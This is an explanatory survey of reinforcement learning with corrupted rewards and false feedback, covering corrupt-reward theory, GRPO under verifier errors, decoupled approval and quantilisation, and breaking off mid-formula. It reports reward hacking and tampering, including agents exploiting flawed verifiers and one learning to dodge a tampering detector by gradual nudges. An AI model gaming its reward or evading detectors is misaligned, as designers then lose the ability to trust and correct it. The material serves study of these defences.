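# Reinforcement learning with corrupted or partly false rewards and feedback

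## How agents learn from feedback, and how the feedback can be wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error rather than from examples of the right action. The agent takes an action, receives a number that scores it, and shifts its behaviour towards actions that scored well. The standard textbook is Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Developers used the method to train AlphaGo, which reached superhuman strength at the board game Go in 2016, and now use it to train language models in mathematics and programming.

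The score comes from a sensor, a human judge or a piece of software, all of which make mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) notes that the scoring program may contain bugs, someone may deceive the supervisor, or the agent itself may hijack the channel that carries the score. The paper therefore distinguishes the true reward, which the designer intends the agent to maximise, from the observed reward, which the agent actually receives. The agent learns only from the observed reward, so where the two differ, practice makes it better at something the designer did not intend. One boat-racing agent, for example, circled a lagoon hitting targets and lost every race.

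### States, actions and policies

MIT's *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of course notes, describes how an agent interacts with its surroundings, called the environment. The agent observes the current state and chooses an action. The environment returns a reward and a new state, and the agent chooses again. It chooses according to a policy, a rule that maps each state to an action or to a probability for each action. In much current work, the policy is a neural network. The agent tries to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

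The simplest case, called a bandit after the slot machine, has one state and several actions. For example, an agent might choose among three levers that pay 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 on average. Pulling one lever doesn't affect the others, so the only difficulty is finding the best one without wasting many pulls on the rest. Regret is the true reward an agent loses compared with the best policy in hindsight. An agent that pulls the 0.5 lever 40 times and the 0.6 lever 60 times has an expected regret of 40 × 0.1 = 4. If a faulty meter displays 0.9 for the worst lever, an agent that trusts the meter will keep pulling that lever and observe high rewards, while its expected regret grows by 0.4 with every pull.

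In most problems an action also changes what comes next. A Markov decision process describes this with a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Regret carries over directly. Everitt and colleagues define it, for a policy π up to time t, as

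$$\mathrm{Reg}_t(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} G_t(\pi') - G_t(\pi)$$

where G is the expected sum of true rewards. The agent cannot work this number out for itself, because it never receives the true reward. Regret is a yardstick for someone standing outside.

Often the agent cannot observe the state either, just as a card player cannot see the other players' hands. This situation is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2020) defines it as an ordinary decision process plus a set of observations and the probability of each observation given the hidden state. The agent has to keep a belief, which assigns a probability to every possible state, and update it as observations arrive. How well the agent performs depends as much on the quality of that belief as on its choice of action.

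### Wordle, a small problem with a hidden state

*Wordle* is a word-guessing game that suits the study of feedback because the hidden state is a single word and the whole set of possibilities fits in a short file. According to the New York Times' help page, the player has six attempts to find a five-letter word. After each guess, the game colours each letter green if it is in the right position, yellow if it belongs elsewhere in the word, and grey if the word does not contain it.

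The original Wordle had 2,315 possible answers and accepted 12,972 words as guesses. According to *Effective Wordle Heuristics* (2024), the New York Times cut the answers to 2,309 in February 2022 and later added 1,881 allowed guesses. Much of the published analysis still uses the original lists. It also generally assumes that every answer is equally likely, as *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Wordle* (Bhambri, Bhattacharjee and Bertsekas, 2022) notes about its own analysis and others'. That assumption is an approximation for today's game because editors now curate the daily word.

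Suppose the secret word is GUARD and the player tries DRAMA.

| D | R | A | M | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | yellow | green | grey | grey |

D and R are yellow because they are in GUARD but not where the player put them. The first A is green because it is in the right place. The second A is grey even though GUARD contains an A, which beginners and hastily written programs get wrong. Rosenbaum (2022), in *Finding a Winning Strategy for Wordle is NP-complete*, states the exact rule. The game marks the greens first, then colours the remaining letters from left to right. A letter turns yellow only if the secret word has a copy of it that no green or earlier yellow tile has used. GUARD has one A, and the green tile uses it, so the last A is grey.

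So the final grey tile means that the word has only one A, which rules out AWARD. The help page's short explanation, that a grey letter is not in the word, is false here. A program that applied it literally would misinterpret a correct clue. It would treat the green A and the grey A as contradictory and eliminate every word on its list, including GUARD.

The belief in Wordle takes a very simple form. Cunanan and Thielscher (2023), in *On Optimal Strategies for Wordle and General Guessing Games*, define the candidate set C after n guesses as

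$$C = \bigcap_{i=1}^{n} \{\, s \in S : a(g_i, s) = r_i \,\}$$

S is the list of answers, gᵢ is the i-th guess, rᵢ is the row of colours returned (a response, not a reward), and a(gᵢ, s) is the row that the guess would have produced if s were the secret. The set contains every answer that would have produced exactly the colours seen so far. After DRAMA, it still contains BOARD, HEARD, READY and a few others besides GUARD. If all answers were equally likely at the start, each remaining answer has the same probability and every other word has probability zero.

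This elimination works very well when the clues are true. *Effective Wordle Heuristics* collects results showing that the best strategy opens with SALET, averages 3.42 guesses over the original list, and never needs more than five. Bhambri and colleagues quote one team's report that finding it took days on a 64-core machine. But a single false colour can remove the secret word from the set, and later true clues cannot restore it, so an agent needs a different kind of belief for games with false clues.

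### How a reward changes the policy

A neural network has adjustable numbers, its parameters, and learning means changing them. The policy-gradient method does this by sampling. The agent tries an action. If the action did better than expected, training nudges the parameters so that the action becomes more probable in that state; if it did worse, the nudge goes the other way. In a formula:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}\left[ A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \right]$$

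The left side is the change in the parameters θ that raises the expected reward fastest. On the right, π_θ(a | s) is the probability the policy gives to action a in state s, and the gradient of its logarithm is the direction in which to change θ to make that action more likely. A is the advantage, the reward minus a baseline for what the agent could expect anyway. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a language model in mathematics, writes a family of training methods in this form, as a coefficient multiplied by the gradient of a log-probability. For one of these methods, plain imitation of human examples, the coefficient is always 1.

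The reward enters the formula only through A. A false score can therefore make a push too weak or too strong, cancel it, or reverse it, but the push always concerns an action that the agent tried.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is used to train language models. The model receives a question and writes an answer, and a verifier (a program or a model that checks answers) gives a reward of 1 or 0. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, traces the term to the training recipe of the Tülu 3 models and its popularity to the DeepSeek-R1 model. A verifier for mathematics might extract the final answer and compare it with an answer key, while a verifier for code runs the program against a set of tests. When the model replies only once to each question, the setup is close to a bandit problem, with the question as the state, the complete answer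 as the action, and a single reward.

RLVR still needs a baseline. An older algorithm, PPO, gets one by training a further network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* introduced a cheaper way, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO. The model answers the same question G times, and the average reward of the group serves as the baseline:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

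Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token (word or piece of a word) in the answer receives that advantage. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) links such large groups to the way the advantage compares an answer only with other answers to the same prompt, which means those other answers have to be informative.

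The experiments on verifier errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) used groups of four answers, which is few enough to work through by hand. One of the arithmetic questions is 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which equals 79.637. Suppose a model gives the four answers below. With a correct verifier, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The right answer therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

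| Answer | Advantage, correct verifier | Advantage, 79.647 also accepted | Advantage, 79.637 refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79.637 (right) | +1.73 | +1 | 0 |
| 79.647 | −0.58 | +1 | 0 |
| 80 | −0.58 | −1 | 0 |
| −33.054 | −0.58 | −1 | 0 |

If the verifier also accepts 79.647, perhaps because it tolerates small differences, training pushes the model towards the near miss as strongly as towards the right answer. If it instead rejects 79.637, all four rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the group. If it makes both mistakes, the near miss gets the +1.73 advantage, and training pushes the model away from the right answer along with the other two. An error on one answer also affects the rest of the group, as when accepting 79.647 changed the advantages of the other three answers, even though their own rewards were correct.

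Gupta and Joshi report that groups with equal rewards are common even when the verifier is right, since a model may solve an easy question every time and a hard one never. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, filters these groups out. Dr. GRPO, another variant, omits the division by the standard deviation. The original GRPO also limits how much training changes the model in two ways, which affect how much harm bad rewards do. Clipping limits how far one update can move the probabilities, and a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, keeps the trained model close to a reference copy.

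### Two channels: the reward and the clue

*ABBEL* (2025) treats Wordle as a POMDP in which each guess returns a reward and an observation, both of which depend on the guess and the secret word. The reward is 1 if that guess is the secret word and falls within the six attempts, and 0 otherwise. The observation is the coloured clue, which gives the agent information about the hidden state during a game. The agent uses the clue to choose its next guess and learns from the reward.

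False rewards and false clues harm an agent in different ways. Suppose an agent is learning Wordle with correct colours, but a faulty scoring program rewards every game that opens with DRAMA, won or lost. The agent's belief about the secret word stays accurate, but training gives it no reason to act on that belief. If instead the scoring is correct and one colour in ten is false, the agent loses games because its belief is wrong. Training still favours winning, though, so a policy that takes in all the rows so far can learn not to trust any single row completely. False clues can also still spoil games after training ends, when rewards no longer affect the agent.

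In some designs, the agent's evidence and its reward come partly or entirely from the same feedback. In a bandit, the payout is both the reward and the only evidence about the lever. Anderson and Meyer (2022), in *Finding the optimal human strategy for Wordle using maximum correct letter probabilities*, trained an agent that earned 2 points for each yellow letter, 5 for each green, 25 for a win and −15 for a loss. A single miscoloured tile would corrupt both the clue and the reward. Even when every colour is correct, this scheme can give more points for a loss than for a win. Winning on the first guess scores 50, while six guesses with four greens each and then a loss score 105. Their experiment used a discount factor, which shrinks later rewards, of 0.05. Each round therefore counted for a twentieth of the one before, and the agent would not have gained by prolonging a game. With a discount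 factor near 1, it might have.

### Random, systematic, exploitable and adversarial errors

A verifier that answers only yes or no can make two kinds of error. Its false positive rate, ρ⁺, is the share of wrong answers it rewards, and its false negative rate, ρ⁻, is the share of correct answers it doesn't reward. In one comparison cited by Gupta and Joshi on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker had a false negative rate of 10.4% and no false positives, while a language model acting as verifier had a false negative rate of 16.2% and a false positive rate of 33.6%. The two rates combine into J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, the part of the reward signal that remains after random errors.

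Both rates depend on how the designer defines the true reward. Rewarding a lucky guess is a false positive if the designer wants valid reasoning, but not if the designer only wants correct final answers.

Error rates do not show how the errors are structured, which matters a good deal. Egashira and colleagues call an error random when, given the true reward, it does not depend on the question or the answer. For example, a checker might reverse each verdict with a probability of one in five. The policy cannot learn to provoke or avoid such errors, so the error rates stay constant throughout training.

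A systematic error depends on some property of the question or the answer. For example, a checker that compares text character by character marks "0.5" wrong when the answer key has "1/2". Because this mistake is consistent, the policy can learn to avoid it by writing fractions. The checker's false negative rate then falls during training, even though the checker hasn't changed.

An exploitable error is a systematic false positive that the policy can learn to produce consistently. For example, Gupta and Joshi mention language-model judges that approve a response containing only a colon. Such a flaw does damage only if the policy finds it. GRPO can reinforce only answers that appear in a sampled group, so a trigger the model never writes gets no advantage, whatever reward the judge would have given it, while one that occasionally appears among failed attempts gets a large advantage. The false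 positive rate before training is therefore a poor guide to the damage, because it describes answers the model gave before training could reinforce the trigger.

Adversarial errors are chosen by an opponent to do the most harm. An opponent without limits could change all the feedback, so the theory sets a corruption budget, C, which is the total amount by which the opponent may alter it. For example, an opponent might be allowed to overturn ten verdicts out of a thousand after studying the answers. The error rate is 1%, no higher than that of a fairly good checker, but all ten errors can fall on the one comparison that decides which policy looks best. Some budgets use other units. Everitt and colleagues limit the number of states in which the reward may be corrupt, but not the size of each corruption.

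Most of these terms also apply to clues. A game might flip colours at random, always miscolour repeated letters, or let an opponent lie once per game, whenever it chooses. Exploitable errors are the exception, because an agent has no reason to seek out false clues unless the colours themselves earn points, as they did for Anderson and Meyer's agent.

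## When the true reward cannot be recovered from the observed one

More data averages out random errors in the reward, but not systematic ones. If a meter always wrongly reads 1 in one room, an agent that visits the room a million times only grows more certain of the wrong number. Everitt and colleagues developed a theory of systematic errors in 2017, asking what an agent needs, beyond the rewards it observes, to find out which of those rewards are false.

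### The corrupt reward process

The theory takes an ordinary Markov decision process and adds one part, a corruption function. Each state s has a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1, and the agent observes

$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$$

where C_s is a fixed rule for that state which turns the true reward into the number the agent receives. The result is a corrupt reward Markov decision process, or CRMDP. In most states the rule changes nothing. The paper's example of a state where it does is a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower. There C_s returns 1 whatever the true reward is. In the boat race, C raises the reward on the loop in the lagoon and leaves the rest of the course alone. The true reward on that loop is 0, because the boat makes no progress along the track.

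The agent does not know which world it is in. The theory expresses this ignorance as a class 𝓜 of possible processes, and it judges a policy by its worst-case regret, meaning its regret in whichever member of the class suits it least:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_t(\mathcal M,\pi)=\max_{\mu\in\mathcal M}\mathrm{Reg}_t(\mu,\pi)$$

This standard is harsh, because a policy that does well in 999 worlds and terribly in one is scored only on that one. But it suits the problem, since an agent that searches for high rewards is also searching for errors that look like high rewards, which is how the boat ended up in the lagoon.

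### Worlds that look the same

The No Free Lunch theorem of Everitt and colleagues applies when the class of possible worlds contains every possible true reward function and every possible corruption function. It states that any policy's worst-case regret is then at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each world with one in which the true rewards are reversed.

1. Take any world μ, with true reward Ṙ and corruption C. Build a mirror world μ⁻ with the same states, actions and transitions, but with true reward 1 − Ṙ(s) and a corruption function that flips its input first, so that C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x).
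2. Both worlds show the agent the same rewards, since C⁻_s(1 − Ṙ(s)) = C_s(Ṙ(s)). The agent therefore has the same experiences with the same probabilities, and behaves identically in both.
3. At every step the true rewards of the two worlds add up to 1. Over t steps, a policy that collects G in μ collects t − G in the mirror world.
4. Let M be the most that any policy can collect in μ, and m the least. The most that any policy can collect in the mirror world is then t − m. So the policy's regret is M − G in μ and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror world.
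5. These two regrets add up to M − m, so the larger of them is at least (M − m)/2. And M − m is the regret of the worst policy in μ. Choosing the μ that makes this difference largest completes the proof.

The robot has just two options: standing in the shower, where it observes a reward of 1, and baking cakes in the kitchen, where it observes 0. In one possible world both observations are correct, and in the other the true rewards are swapped. The robot can't learn which world it is in, because it observes the same rewards in both. If it always showers, it loses nothing in the first world and a full point per step in the second. If it always bakes, the losses are reversed. If it splits its time evenly, it loses half a point per step in either world. No policy can guarantee a smaller loss, which is what the factor of one half means.

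With more states, the worst-case regret can be higher than the theorem's one half. If the agent can move freely among ten states, it spends at most a tenth of its time in at least one of them. The class includes a world with the same observations in which that state has a true reward of 1 and the other nine have 0. The agent's regret in that world is at least 0.9 per step.

Everitt and colleagues concede that the theorem is unsurprising, since a class that allows every corruption leaves no connection between observed and true reward. The theorem is useful because it means a designer has to state what the connection is. They reject one obvious candidate, that the observed reward is never off by more than some small amount, because their own examples violate it. In the shower and lagoon examples, the observed reward is high and the true reward is zero or close to it.

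*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) instead calls a substitute reward unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. An observed reward can be wrong in every state and still meet this condition, for instance if it is always half the true one. But the agent cannot run this test itself. The robot, for example, receives identical observations in its two worlds, although the observed reward is perfect in one and favors the wrong behavior in the other.

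### Two corrupt states out of ten

Real sensors are not wrong everywhere, so the paper adds assumptions that make the agent's task much easier. The designers may know of some safe states, where the observed reward is always correct. At most q of the remaining states, called risky, are corrupt. The agent can reach every state and stay in any of them. For any threshold δ, at most a fraction δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ, so at least half of them have a true reward of 0.5 or more. This last condition rules out worlds where the only good state has a false observed reward of 0.

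Even so, an agent can do almost as badly as possible. Suppose there are ten risky states, two of which may be corrupt, and any safe states are worth only 0.1, so staying in them doesn't help. The agent can move from any state to any other in one step. It visits all ten risky states and observes rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0.

| State | Observed reward | True reward, world A | True reward, world B |
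|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 2 to 9 | 0.2 to 0.9 | as observed | as observed |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

An agent that maximises observed reward moves to state 10 and stays there. In world B it collects 0.1 per step, while state 1 would have given 1.0, so its average regret is 0.9. With n risky states, the same construction gives an average regret of 1 − 1/n.

Even a Bayesian agent, which assigns a probability to every possible world and maximises the expected *true* reward, can do badly. It treats the observed reward only as evidence, but after visiting all ten states it has all the evidence it will ever get, and it settles in the state with the highest expected true reward under its beliefs. If it considers corruption rare, it picks state 10 and does badly in world B. If it distrusts perfect scores and picks state 9, the class contains a world in which state 9 is worth 0.1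 and state 1 is worth 1.0. If it picks state 1, it loses 0.9 per step in world A, where nothing is corrupt. The theorem's only exception is an agent whose beliefs are so even that no state ever stands out.

The theorem concerns only the worst world in the class. An agent that gives world B a probability of 1% and world A the rest expects to lose only 0.009 per step by choosing state 10, so by its own beliefs it is acting well. But the theorem does show that whether the choice is good depends entirely on whether those beliefs are right, and that observing more rewards will not correct them if they are wrong.

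### Observing a state from somewhere else

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent can learn the reward of the shower only by standing in the shower, where its sensor fails. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider decoupled feedback. When the agent is in state s, it receives the name of a randomly chosen state s′ and the reward of s′ as observed from s, which is blank if s gives no information about s′. For example, a robot in the kitchen could ask a person there what showering is worth.

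A world with two states and rewards of 0 or 1 is enough to show the difference. The agent knows that at most one state is corrupt. Each pair in the table gives the rewards of states 1 and 2, in that order, with a dash for a blank.

| Feedback | Seen from state 1 | Seen from state 2 | True rewards still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (0, –) | (–, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

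The agent knows that at most one state can give false reports. With ordinary feedback, it can rule out only (1, 0) as the true rewards, because both readings would then be false. The true rewards may still be (0, 1), or they may be (0, 0) if state 2 is corrupt or (1, 1) if state 1 is corrupt. With decoupled feedback, the agent can conclude that the true rewards are (0, 1), because any other answer would mean that both states had given false reports.

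For larger worlds, the paper proves that the agent can learn every true reward if each state is observed from a safe state or from more than 2q states, where q is the maximum number of corrupt states. The agent can believe a report from a safe state. Otherwise, it takes a majority vote. If two states may be corrupt and five report on the shower, at least three reports are correct and agree with each other, so they outvote the others. With only four reports, the vote could tie.

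The two-state example has only two observers, and the rule requires three for q = 1. The example still works because the reports happen to agree. If state 1 had reported (0, 1) and state 2 had reported (1, 1), the agent would know that one of them was corrupt but not which.

Under these conditions the Bayesian agent's average regret falls to zero in the long run, though this may take a very long time. In the proof, the agent moves at random until it has seen every state from every other state, which takes at most 4D|A|^{2D}|S|³ steps in expectation. Here |A| is the number of actions, |S| is the number of states, and D is the diameter, the expected travel time between the two states furthest apart. For a five-by-five grid with five moves, D is 8 and the bound is about 8 × 10¹⁶ steps. The theorem guarantees only that the time is finite, but a sensible exploration strategy would need far fewer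 steps than this bound.

Everitt and colleagues use the conditions to compare ways of teaching an agent. Ordinary reinforcement learning meets them only when there is no corruption. Learning from stories does well because a story heard almost anywhere can describe any state. Careful human evaluations given when the agent is back in the laboratory also do well. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward from watching a person act, is a borderline case because a person's choice mostly reveals information about nearby states. In one of their examples, an agent always misreads the person's action in state 2 as an attempt to stay there. The world moves to state 1 half the time, which is equally consistent with a person who tries to stay and fails half the time and one who tries to leave and fails half the time. Nothing the agent observes from state 1 can distinguish the two explanations,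 so it stays in state 2 permanently.

### Who vouches for the safe states?

The laboratory is the paper's example of a safe place, where the designers have made it "(virtually) certain" that no corruption occurs. People have to establish that certainty by inspecting the equipment, because the agent can't derive it from rewards. Reports from a safe state must also be true about *every* state observed from it, so working equipment isn't enough. A supervisor who has the wrong idea about showers will give a false report even in a perfectly wired laboratory.

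Everitt and colleagues assume that corruption depends on where the agent is. This is reasonable for a short circuit but much less so for human misjudgement, since a supervisor who misjudges a question will do so wherever the agent is. They acknowledge this and suggest that irrational or mistaken supervisors need a different analysis. They also note that the No Free Lunch argument carries over to decoupled feedback, because an agent cannot distinguish a world without corruption from one in which all states are corrupt in the same way.

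If five observers each err 10% of the time, independently, a majority of them is wrong in about 0.9% of cases. If all five err together because they rely on the same faulty source, the majority is wrong in 10% of cases, so the four extra observers don't reduce the error rate. The same is true of a panel of language-model judges that share a blind spot. The condition of more than 2q observers is still correct in such cases, but q is then close to the number of observers, so the condition cannot be met.

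### Asking about an action the agent did not take

Everitt and colleagues left open what happens when the agent's actions can change the corruption itself. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) studied that case with neural-network policies in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. Their agents learn from approval, a score for an action that accounts for its later consequences, so the agent needs to maximise only the next score. At each step, the policy samples two actions independently. The agent takes one and asks for approval of the other, and training uses only that approval score.

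Suppose the policy is equally likely to work or to tamper with the scoring device. Working should score 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 to the next score the device shows. An ordinary agent observes 1 after working and 10 after tampering, so it learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, the score is 10 too high half the time, regardless of which action the question is about. Answers about working average 1 + 5 = 6 and answers about tampering average 0 + 5 = 5, which preserves the true difference of 1. In the policy gradient, the added 5 acts like a baseline and cancels out on average.

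In the experiment, an agent collects apples in a simulated three-dimensional room. The distance between two blocks in the room encodes the feedback, so the agent can change its feedback by pushing a block. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
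| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of an independent action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on the true reward, out of the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the drop in tampering from 78% to 6% came from learning from approval rather than from decoupling. Agents that learned from approval without decoupling were already down to 18%, because they had no reason to seek out the blocks for later gain and tampered only when they came across them. The approval scores also came from a network that Uesato and colleagues had trained beforehand on the true reward, which an agent with a corrupt reward lacks. Decoupling itself accounts for the drop from 18% to 6%, measured with the policy-gradient method and averaged over two training runs. This is still a real improvement,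 since it brings tampering down to the level of an agent that gains nothing from touching the blocks.

Using the detector was worse than using no detector. It had caught every episode in which an earlier agent tampered, but the agent trained against it learned to nudge both blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The guarantee assumes that tampering shifts all answers equally, which Uesato and colleagues consider too strong an assumption for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the score only for questions about themselves. For example, an assistant that flatters its user might raise the user's opinion of flattery in particular, and the gap between the two averages would then be wrong.

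### Using the shape of the rewards

A reading can also look wrong next to its neighbours. Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, assume that the true reward changes gradually from state to state while corruption makes it jump. Formally, a distance d between states limits how far true rewards can differ:

$$|\dot R(x) - \dot R(y)| \le d(x,y)$$

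Their program measures how much each state's observed reward violates this rule when compared with the rewards of all the other states. It marks states as corrupt in order, starting with the largest violation, and stops when it reaches a state that no longer conflicts with any unmarked one. It then replaces each corrupt reward with the lowest value the rule permits.

In their test grid, the true reward is 10 at the goal in one corner and falls to 6 along the far edges. Two other corners have a true reward of 6 but an observed reward of 11. One of them has neighbours with observed rewards of 7 and 6. With distance counted in moves, the rewards of adjacent tiles may differ by at most 1, so 11 is impossible. The lowest permitted value is 7 − 1 = 6, which happens to be the true reward.

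A standard agent trained on the displayed rewards went straight to a corner with a false reward and earned an average true reward of 48. With the correction, it earned 64, as much as an agent trained on the true rewards, but it needed 57,000 episodes instead of 31,410. In a second grid, the best route had to cross corrupt tiles, which breaks a condition of the optimality proof. The corrected agent still reached 64, but needed about twice as much training.

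This method works without safe states or outside observers, but someone has to supply a distance with the right scale. An error that raised the robot's reward gradually as it approached the shower would pass the test. True rewards can also jump. In Wordle, when the secret word is GUARD, guessing GUARD earns 1 and guessing BOARD earns 0. If every pair of words is far enough apart for the test to accept this jump, the test also accepts any pattern of rewards between 0 and 1, so it detects no errors in that range. A more selective distance would require knowing the secret word.

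### Choosing at random among good enough options

An agent with no outside source of information can still avoid relying entirely on the highest observed reward. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed this approach and called it quantilisation. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, illustrates the danger of maximising with an agent that has to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash.

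Everitt and colleagues apply the idea to corrupt rewards. Their δ-quantilising agent visits every state, lists those whose observed reward is at least δ, picks one at random with equal probability, and stays there. The guarantee follows in two steps. Since good states are plentiful, the list has at least (1 − δ)|S| entries. At most q of them are corrupt and, at worst, worthless, so the expected true reward per step is at least

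$$\delta\left(1 - \frac{q}{(1-\delta)|S|}\right)$$

A higher δ makes each honest state on the list worth more but shortens the list, which gives the corrupt states a larger share of it. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), and the average regret is then at most

$$1-\left(1-\sqrt{q/|S|}\right)^2$$

| Share of states that may be corrupt | Bound on average regret |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.19 |
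| 4% | 0.36 |
| 10% | 0.53 |

Quantilisation's regret bound rises steeply with the share of states that may be corrupt. The paper does not compare this bound with the regret from picking a state at random, ignoring the observed reward. If good states are as plentiful as the assumption requires and none of them are known to be safe, a randomly picked state is worth more than 0.5 on average, so random choice has a regret below 0.5. Once more than about 8.6% of states may be corrupt, quantilisation's bound exceeds 0.5, which is a weaker guarantee than random choice gives.

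It can do better than the bound. In the ten-state example with q = 2, the best threshold is about 0.55, so states 6 to 10 qualify. Their true rewards in world B are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1, which average 0.62 and give a regret of 0.38. Choosing a state at random would give a regret of 0.45, and both agents in the earlier theorem have a regret of 0.9.

Randomness helps here because seeking high rewards leads the agent to corrupt states. If corrupt states were scattered at random, choosing randomly would not help. It also matters whether the agent randomises over actions or over states. Suppose one action out of ten leads to an honest state worth nearly 1, and the other nine lead to a corrupt state that displays 1 but is worth 0. An agent that usually takes the best-looking action and sometimes a random one ends up in the corrupt state nearly all the time, since even its random actions mostly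 lead there. A quantiliser with a threshold of one half or less chooses randomly between the two states, so it picks the honest state half the time.

Few real tasks let an agent earn reward by standing still. For tasks that don't, Everitt and colleagues define a more general quantiliser, which picks at random among policies that earn their rewards in separate sets of states. It must first estimate the value of every possible policy, and they call it unsuitable for practical use. They speculate that in the boat race, where circling scored about 20% more than a winning strategy, a quantiliser could give up about a fifth of the observed score and choose among many ways of winning.

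The experiments tested quantilisation on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1, but its true reward was 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. Each agent ran 100 times, with a million steps per run. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-term value of each action, made a random move 10% of the time. A softmax version chose actions with higher estimated values more often. The table gives the average true reward per step.

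| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning observed a reward of about 0.92 per step throughout, so it would have looked successful from its own records. The quantiliser's three thresholds all admit the same tiles, namely the goals and the corrupt one. By definition it should choose evenly among them, which would give an average true reward of 0.45 with one goal, 0.60 with two and 0.72 with four. The results for two and four goals fit, but the one-goal result of 0.049 means that the agent ended on the corrupt tile in roughly 95 of 100 runs, instead of the expected 50 or so. Something other than the threshold rule must have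 influenced the choice, so the one-goal results are poor evidence for the theory.

Results also vary widely between runs. The standard deviations are between 0.32 and 0.45 with two or four goals, because a run tends to end either on a goal or on the corrupt tile. With two goals, about a third of the runs earn almost nothing. Quantilisation lowers the expected regret, but a designer who builds only one robot may still get one that earns almost nothing.

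*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) treats quantilisation as a middle way between imitating demonstrations and maximising the observed reward. The agent imitates only the best-scoring part of the demonstrations, which limits how far it can depart from them, much as a KL penalty keeps a language model near its reference copy. If one demonstration in a thousand exploits a flaw in the score and the agent imitates the top tenth, at most one in a hundred of the demonstrations it imitates exploits the flaw. The quantiliser earned more true reward than either pure imitation or ordinary reinforcement learning in versions of the control tasks Mountain Car and Hopper and the game Video Pinball that were altered so that observed and true rewards differed.

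That protection depends on the quality of the demonstrations. A discussion under the online post *when to use quantilization* considers a school that hires teachers by a performance metric, and raises the possibility that all of them exploit the metric as far as they can. The top tenth would then be the teachers who exploit it best, so choosing among them at random would not help the school.

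## What random reward errors do to learning

Random errors in the reward average out over many answers, but they still weaken the learning signal. The two error rates determine how much.

### The part of the signal that survives

A wrong answer earns an observed reward of 1 with probability ρ⁺. A right answer earns it with probability 1 − ρ⁻, which equals ρ⁺ + J. If r is the true reward (1 or 0) and r̃ is the observed reward, one formula covers both cases:

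$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r] = \rho^+ + J\,r$$

With a false positive rate of 0.2 and a false negative rate of 0.1, J is 0.7. Wrong answers receive an average reward of 0.2, and right answers receive 0.9. On average, the errors narrow the gap between right and wrong answers from 1 to 0.7, then add 0.2 to the reward for every answer.

GRPO compares each answer with the mean of its group. If the model answers correctly with probability p, the average observed reward is ρ⁺ + Jp. Subtracting it gives

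$$(\rho^+ + J\,r) - (\rho^+ + J\,p) = J\,(r - p)$$

The bonus disappears because every answer in the group receives it. If p is 0.25, a right answer has an average advantage of 0.525 instead of 0.75, and a wrong one has −0.175 instead of −0.25. On average, training still pushes in the right direction, but at 70% of the strength. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) that J multiplies the whole average gradient in Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation.

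The original GRPO does divide by the standard deviation of the observed rewards, and noise changes that number too. The average gradient then shrinks by the factor

$$\alpha = J\,\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}, \qquad q = \rho^+ + J\,p$$

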